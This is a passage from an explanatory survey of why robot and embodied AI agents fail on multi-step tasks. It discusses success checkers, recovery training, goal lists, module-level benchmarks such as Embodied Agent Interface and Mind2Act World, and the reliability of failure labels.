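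Wang and colleagues built such a system, Thea, for real robots. After every manipulation, a separate vision-language model compares the camera images with a description of the expected result. It reports success, failure or work in progress, and gives a reason for any failure. It was right in 93.3 percent of 90 test cases. All its errors were of the harmful kind, in which it classified failed or unfinished actions as successful.

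They tested Thea at three levels of difficulty. At L1, the robot puts one object in a basket. At L2, it puts every object on the table in the basket, and at L3 it carries an object from one table to another. Thea had the highest success rate at all three levels. Its lead was small at L1 and grew as the tasks got longer, as the calculation predicts. One of the alternatives was π<sub>0.5</sub> on its own. Thea's advantage over it didn't come from a better policy, because π<sub>0.5</sub> is also one of the policies that Thea calls to manipulate objects. But Thea also keeps a map of objects and replans as it goes, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these features from the effect of the checks. Each level had only 15 or 20 trials per method.

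The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a failed attempt often leaves the robot in a worse position. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports experiments in which a real robot made filter coffee, a task of about four minutes. After failures at two steps involving the filter, the robot's ordinary policy recovered in only 14 of 100 trials at one and 8 of 100 at the other. If retries in the example above worked 14 percent of the time, even a perfect checker would raise five-step success to only about 56 percent.

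### Training for untidy states

The ordinary policy probably recovers so rarely because it was trained on few failures. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, an account by the 2025 winners, says that the challenge's training data contain only successful demonstrations. A robot trained on them has no examples of what to do when a filter has slipped halfway into the cup.

Training for these situations can make a large difference. In the coffee experiments, a small added network adjusted the robot's next movements based on what it had just done. With this network, the robot recovered in 94 of 100 trials at the first step and 82 of 100 at the second. The main policy was unchanged, so the gain came from learning how to continue after a failure.

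The effect on whole tasks was smaller. On the public BEHAVIOR cases, the same project's complete system, which diagnoses failures and corrects movements, succeeded 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for its action policies alone. On the official hidden test, entries under the names of the complete system and the action model scored 32.0 and 30.9 percent. These may not be the same versions that were tested on the public cases, but the lower scores are a reason to be cautious about results on public cases.

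Rui and colleagues argue that skills need training on the states in which earlier skills leave the robot, because additional clean demonstrations would only add practice where the skills already work. The coffee results support this only indirectly, because they concern recovery from failures at two known steps, whereas the transition to the next skill can go wrong even after the previous one succeeded.

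### Keeping a list of open goals

An agent can also lose track of a goal without failing at any movement, and an accurate list of what remains can prevent this. Bernat and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b with three kinds of record. The model did better with a correct list of completed and remaining goals, supplied by the benchmark, than when it had to work from the full history. When a second copy of the model wrote the record, either as a paragraph or as a structured list, results were worse than with no separate record. The second copy left things out, and the copy choosing the actions could not recover them. Cutting the history also lowered success on tasks without disturbances, from 5.7 percent with the full history to 3.0 percent with the last 32 messages and 1.0 percent with the last eight.

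Serval's counting experiment shows the same benefit from an accurate record. Irrelevant text before each record disrupted the model's count in 15 of 20 runs, but in none of the 20 runs where an exact reminder of the current state came first. The reminder came from a program that had the right answer, and a household robot would rarely have such a program.

*ChainWorld* (2026) joins ordinary desktop tasks into chains and gives them to the agent either in one prompt or one at a time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more when they received the tasks one at a time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low both ways. A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the difference, because both versions allowed 75 steps per task and the single prompt let the agent divide its steps freely. Separate prompts probably helped for the same reasons that splitting the phone instructions by hand helped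 in UI-NEXUS.

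## Tests that trace a failure to its stage

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put the leftover soup in the fridge and wipe the table, and the soup ends up on the floor. The robot may have gripped the bowl badly, or it may have picked up the bowl before opening the fridge and dropped it while trying to open the door. Researchers look for the responsible stage mainly by testing each stage separately with correct inputs, comparing tasks that mostly need one ability with tasks that need several, or labeling what went wrong in records of failed episodes.

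Testing one stage separately shows whether a model can do that stage's work under good conditions. Comparing tasks that need one ability with tasks that combine several shows whether success drops further than the single-ability results would predict. Labeling a failure by stage shows where it became visible. To prove that a stage caused the failure, researchers have to change that stage and run the same task again, as in the experiments that supplied a plan or perfect perception.

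### Testing each stage with correct inputs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 language models on household tasks from two simulators, BEHAVIOR (the forerunner of BEHAVIOR-1K) and VirtualHome. They divided the work into four modules. The last two columns give the best score that any model achieved:

| Module | What the model receives | What it produces | BEHAVIOR | VirtualHome |
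|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | instruction and starting state | the goals, as a formula | F1 of 82.7 | F1 of 42.7 |
| Subgoal decomposition | correct goals and starting state | an ordered list of states to reach | 60% | 89% |
| Action sequencing | correct goals, starting state and rules for actions | a list of actions | 81% | 78% |
| Transition modelling | names of the relevant actions | what each action requires and changes | F1 of 69.5 | F1 of 48.9 |

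Because the planning modules receive the correct goals, misreading the instruction can't cause errors in the plan. The simulators treat actions as symbols, so "grasp the soap" succeeds whenever its preconditions hold. The tests therefore don't measure whether a robot could keep hold of the soap.

F1 combines two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's listed goals that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of the correct goals that the model listed:

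$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On VirtualHome, the best model, o1-preview, found 65 percent of the correct goals (recall), but only 32 percent of the goals it listed were correct (precision). Models often listed intermediate steps as goals, as when GPT-4o included an open freezer for a task about drinking. Models also took everyday wording too literally. When the task was to serve a meal, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate.

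A low F1 doesn't mean an equally low success rate, since an agent that opens the freezer unnecessarily can still deliver the drink. The module also tests reading and grounding together, because the model has to understand the sentence and name particular objects and states.

In action sequencing on BEHAVIOR, the most common error for all 18 models was a missing step, such as not opening a container before taking an onion out of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out a necessary step in 25 percent of tasks and put steps in the wrong order in 5 percent. GPT-4o made these errors in 36 and 9 percent of tasks, and o1-preview in 6 and 0 percent. These models had more trouble working out unstated prerequisites than ordering the steps they included. However, a run may stop at the first impossible action, so these counts can miss errors later in the plan.

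Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's success in action sequencing on BEHAVIOR fell as the number of goals increased. It also fell, with some fluctuation, as the correct list of actions got longer. Tasks with more goals usually need more actions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. It also has no product baseline, and multiplication alone might account for the drop.

### Joining the modules

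In another experiment, Li and colleagues had each model infer the goals from the instruction and then plan for those goals. These plans were about as easy to execute as plans made from the correct goals, but they less often achieved what the instruction asked for. A plan for the wrong goal can still run, so a test that only checks for impossible actions will not detect that the model misread the instruction.

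Replacing part of a system with a correct version doesn't always help. In one VirtualHome task, a planning program needed definitions of walking, plugging in and switching on. It found a plan when all three definitions were correct, and also when GPT-4o had written all three. When Li and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's definitions of walking and switching on but kept its definition of plugging in, the program found no plan.

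The reason is that GPT-4o had made two errors that cancelled out. Its definition of plugging in didn't account for devices that have a switch but no plug. Its definition of switching on didn't require the device to be plugged in, so the first error did no harm. This complicates experiments that give an agent a correct plan or correct object labels. If success doesn't rise, the replaced stage may still have been faulty, because the other stages may have depended on its faults.

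### Newer scores on the same modules

Results from 2026 are mixed. *ReCAPA* (2026) presents a method for preventing early errors from spreading through a plan. On BEHAVIOR, it reports a goal-interpretation F1 of 84.8, slightly above the best score from 2024, and success rates of 77 percent in action sequencing and 53 percent in subgoal decomposition. Li and colleagues had measured higher success rates for o1-preview on both tasks, although *ReCAPA* presents its results as better than o1-preview's. On VirtualHome, ReCAPA scored 94.5 percent in subgoal decomposition, above the best earlier score.

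*Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) ran the four modules only on VirtualHome. The highest success rates in its main results were 36 percent for action sequencing and 73 percent for subgoal decomposition, well below the best scores from 2024. Both papers predate the strongest current models, so we can infer little from them about what those models can do.

### Mind, Act and Mind2Act

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, compared abilities separately and together. Their benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms at a table. They sort the tasks into three groups of ten, which they call views:

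- Mind tasks depend on information that is no longer visible but need only simple movements. In one, the robot plays a card-matching game.
- Act tasks specify what to do but demand precision or good timing. In one, the robot carries loose balls on a tray past obstacles.
- Mind2Act tasks need both, and the result of each action affects what the robot should do next. In a cooking task, the robot adds ingredients in the order of a remembered recipe, watches the temperature and switches the stove to keep-warm at the right moment.

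Each task has three difficulty levels. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested three language-model agents, which move the arms by calling software tools, and six trained policies, which learned from 4,500 demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra did best in all three views. The next table compares its success rates on Mind2Act tasks with the product of its rates on the other two:

| Difficulty | Mind | Act | Product of the two | Mind2Act |
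|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 44% | 28% | 26% |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| Hard | 44% | 34% | 15% | 3% |
| All levels | 52.7% | 39.0% | 20.5% | 12.0% |

At the Easy level, multiplying the Mind and Act success rates accounts for almost the whole drop. A gap between this product and the actual success rate appears only at the harder levels, where the combined tasks also contain more operations. If a Hard task needed one Mind success and two Act successes, the product would be only 5 percent. Human completion times aren't available, but the scripted demonstrations average 71 seconds at Easy and 128 seconds at Hard. If the risk of failure per second stayed constant, success would fall from 26 percent at Easy to about 9 percent at Hard. The actual Hard rate was 3 percent over 100 episodes, so there may be some additional difficulty, but most of the fall could come from the tasks'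 length.

None of the trained policies completed more than 3.6 percent of Mind2Act episodes. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's full state completed every task at every level, so the failures weren't due to impossible tasks.

### Why the three views don't isolate abilities

The three views contain different tasks, which can distort the comparison in either direction. For example, conveyor meal assembly, a Mind2Act task, resembles a Mind task about remembering food orders and an Act task about picking items off a conveyor. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 43 percent of the time on the orders task and 77 percent on the conveyor task. The product of those rates is 33 percent, but the model completed the combined task 60 percent of the time. This one task accounted for half of the model's 36 Mind2Act successes.

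The Act view, too, tests more than execution. In one Act task, the robot must press a button when it lights up. G0.5, a vision-language-action model, failed 190 of 300 episodes. In 90 of these it misread the light, and in 88 it didn't change its response when the light changed. Only eight failures involved the press itself or its timing.

Similarly, the Mind score partly measures movement. GPT-6 Astra completed every episode of a task about avoiding hidden hazards and 93 percent of the card-matching episodes. It never restacked a set of steamer baskets in their original order, which requires lifting and placing the baskets as well as remembering the order. Some trained policies did restack them, although they remembered little in most other Mind tasks. Handling the baskets probably limited GPT-6 Astra at least as much as memory did.

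Huang, Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks a second time with clutter on the table, different surfaces and different lighting. The four vision-language-action models kept 86 to 94 percent of their Act successes but only 28 to 41 percent of their Mind successes. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Mind tasks fell only from 54.7 to 50.7 percent. Since only the appearance of the scene changed, the Mind successes that the vision-language-action models lost must have depended on it. Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest that these models may have remembered what a training scene looked like instead of what was in it. The models may instead have failed to recognise familiar objects under new lighting.

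### Is composition the main problem?

Huang, Wu and colleagues found that most Mind2Act episodes failed before the agent had much reasoning and execution to combine. This seems to conflict with their abstract, which calls combining the two "the main open problem".

Partial scores can show how early an agent fails. Mind2Act World gives up to 100 points for progress, and a successful episode always gets 100. GPT-6 Astra averaged 13.3 points on Mind2Act tasks and succeeded in 12.0 percent of episodes, so its failed episodes averaged about 1.5 points. In 202 of 300 attempts to build a bridge from blocks, G0.5 never picked up a piece. In 299 of 300 attempts to restore a drawing on a whiteboard, it failed before lifting the board off its stand.

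One clear exception is InternW0, a world-action model, which is a type of policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. In 271 of 300 cooking episodes, it turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. It carried out its steps without checking that the pot was ready for the next one, a real failure to connect actions with their results.

The experiment shows that current systems can't complete most of these combined tasks, but it doesn't show that combining abilities is the main obstacle. If an agent never picks up a bridge piece, we can't tell whether it would be good or bad at adjusting a half-built bridge. Huang, Wu and colleagues plan a more direct test that gives agents the physical skills, the information they would otherwise have to remember, or both. If agents still fail when given both, that would be much stronger evidence that combining abilities is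 itself difficult.

### How the diagnosis tool assigns a failure

Huang, Wu and colleagues also labelled every failed episode of G0.5, InternW0 and GPT-6 Astra. Their tool looks for the first error from which the system didn't recover, and ignores errors that it corrected. It then assigns one of 21 codes. Three cover timeouts, repeated actions and unclear evidence, and the other 18 belong to one of three groups:

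- Mind errors involve perception, memory, reasoning or planning, such as choosing the wrong object.
- Act errors involve execution, such as choosing the right object and dropping it.
- Composition errors involve the results of actions, such as moving on without checking that a step worked.

The code doesn't depend on the type of task, so misreading a light in an Act task counts as a Mind error.

A program first applies fixed rules to the simulator's records. If the rules can't settle the case, a language model examines the video and the agent's actions. It can't overturn the rules. People decide the cases that the model marks as uncertain, and those where repeated runs of the model disagree. The shares below leave out the three general codes:

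| System | Failed episodes | Mind | Act | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 | 28% | 41% | 6% |
| InternW0 | 8,220 | 33% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 30% | 55% | 7% |

Execution errors were the largest group for all three systems. For G0.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the most common error was failing to grasp or hold an object. For InternW0, it was poor fine control.

The composition shares are small partly because two-thirds of the tasks were designed to test a single ability. But even if all of GPT-6 Astra's composition errors had occurred in Mind2Act tasks, they would account for at most 16 percent of its 264 failures there. This supports the finding that most of its combined episodes failed for other reasons first.

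People review only the cases in which the model is uncertain or inconsistent, so nobody would review a mistake that it makes confidently and repeatedly. Having people label a random sample of episodes without seeing the model's answers would show how often it makes such mistakes.

### Running out of time, giving up and stopping too soon

It is easier to establish how an episode ended than why it failed. In Mind2Act World, an agent can make at most 150 decisions and can end the episode itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran out of decisions or simulated time in 380 of 900 episodes, while Gemini 4 Argon gave up in 829 of 900. GPT-6 Astra stopped by itself in 460 episodes, 459 of which were failures. In 264 of those, it had used no more than 100 decisions.

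The tool attributed 289 of these 459 failures to execution. Many of the stops came after the arm's motion-planning software rejected the positions GPT-6 Astra chose. A rejected position might count as an execution failure, but the agent may have chosen it because it misjudged where an object was. The agent also stopped when it could have tried another position. Better planning software, more accurate perception or more persistence might each have prevented the same failure, so no single label fully explains it.

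In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures with the Embodied Agent Arena. It combines 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set of geometry problems. It covers geometry, spatial reasoning, where to touch or hold objects, planning, and robot manipulation. A planning or manipulation task succeeds only if every required condition holds, which the evaluator checks whether or not the agent says it has finished.

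Scores on the separate abilities were a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. Qwen-Max answered 68.9 percent of the spatial questions correctly and OpenAI's Astra 69.4 percent, but Astra completed 80 percent of the planning tasks and Qwen-Max only 37 percent. An agent can therefore understand a scene about as well as another and still be much worse at acting in it. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate in manipulation, 48 percent, but completed only 48 percent of the planning tasks. Because the tasks differ between areas, these scores don't show why a particular episode failed.

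Some agents reached the right place and still failed. An agent can walk up to a chair and give the command to sit but not end up seated. It can move the gripper precisely to an object but fail to grasp it, or put something on the fixture around a basin instead of in the basin. These failures look similar in a final score, but putting the object on the wrong part of the fixture is probably a grounding error, while the failed grasp is an execution error. An agent that checked the result before stopping might notice any of these failures.

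An agent can also use up its budget on valid actions, for example by repeatedly adjusting its position. A count of invalid actions would miss this failure. For the strongest planners in the Arena, the tokens used in failed attempts were concentrated in long tasks that involved controlling a body. More computation didn't reliably help. Agents sometimes repaired a program so that it ran but still didn't complete the task, and they sometimes changed correct answers when reviewing their work.

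### One episode with several causes

A failure label can describe what happened accurately but be wrong about the cause. If a robot drops a bowl of soup because it didn't open the fridge first, the label "dropped the bowl" is correct. But a better grip might not have helped for long, because the robot would still have had no free hand to open the door.

Some errors don't cause failure. In subgoal decomposition on VirtualHome, Li and colleagues found unnecessary steps in 24.6 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans, but 89.1 percent of its plans succeeded. These figures add up to 113.7 percent, so at least 13.7 percent of the plans contained an unnecessary step and still succeeded. Simply counting errors in failed episodes could therefore give too much weight to common but harmless mistakes. Mind2Act World's rule avoids part of this problem by ignoring errors that the agent recovers from.

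### Early failures hide later ones

Labelling the first serious error creates a different bias. Suppose a task has four stages and an agent fails each stage it reaches half the time. In 160 episodes, 80 fail at the first stage, 40 at the second, 20 at the third and 10 at the fourth, and 10 succeed. The first stage gets eight times as many labels as the last, although all four are equally hard.

The success rates described earlier correct for this by counting only the episodes that reached each stage, and they are 50 percent at every stage. Because few episodes reach the last stage, starting some episodes after an earlier stage has been completed correctly gives better evidence. Huang, Wu and colleagues plan to do this.

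Labelling the most visible error can create the opposite bias, as with the navigation failure in MineExplorer that began with uncollected coal.

### Different judges, different labels

The result also depends on who or what assigns the labels. Subtracting the cases settled by fixed rules from the totals for Mind2Act World shows how the language model and the human reviewers labelled the rest:

| System | Labelled by | Mind | Act | Composition |
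|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | rules | 45% | 32% | 8% |
| G0.5 | model or people | 17% | 47% | 5% |
| InternW0 | rules | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| InternW0 | model or people | 23% | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | rules | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | model or people | 31% | 56% | 4% |

Judging by the rules alone, perception and reasoning would seem to be the main problem for the two trained policies, but the other reviewers mostly found execution errors. Huang, Wu and colleagues explain that a wrongly remembered object is easier to detect in the simulator's records than a faulty movement. The rules and the other reviewers labelled different episodes, so the table doesn't show how often they would disagree about the same episode. For GPT-6 Astra, both the rules and the reviewers found execution errors in more than half of the cases, which makes that result more convincing.

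When two people label the same episodes, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. With GPT-6 Astra's mix of labels, two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 41 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

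If two people labeling the episodes agreed on 80 percent of them, and 41 percent agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But even perfect agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since two people watching the same video can both miss an earlier cause.

The categories are also partly a matter of choice. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than 60 named types of error from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters. They found it reassuring that separate teams had drawn similar distinctions, but acknowledged that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. The boundary between planning and execution is especially unclear when an agent chooses an arm position it can't reach, which one team might call a bad plan and another a failed movement.

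### The most frequent failures by type of agent

The following table combines these results with the tests described earlier. Evidence is stronger where researchers reran the same task with one thing changed than where they only labelled failures or compared different tasks.

| Type of agent | Most frequent failing stage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policies with text instructions in Crafter | unclear; they often fail at new combinations and at tasks with certain materials | weak, because no test isolates a stage |
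| Vision-language-action models asked for a new task in a familiar scene | grounding, with remembered movements often overriding the instruction | strong for the models tested, because researchers changed the instruction or the objects and kept the scene |
| Trained policies in Mind2Act World | execution, followed by perception and reasoning | moderate, because the labels cover thousands of failures but vary with the judge |
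| Language models planning with symbolic household actions | planning, especially missing steps | strong for models from 2024, weak for current ones |
| Language-model agents on phones | planning and keeping track of progress, about as often as operating the apps | moderate, because the tasks were the same whole and split, but there were only 35 |
| Language-model agents in Minecraft | navigation, which may reflect problems with search, memory or movement | weak, because the labels describe the visible failure |
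| GPT-6 Astra controlling robot arms | execution, especially grasping and fine control | moderate, because rules and other reviewers agree on the largest group, but the test covers one agent and one set of motion tools |
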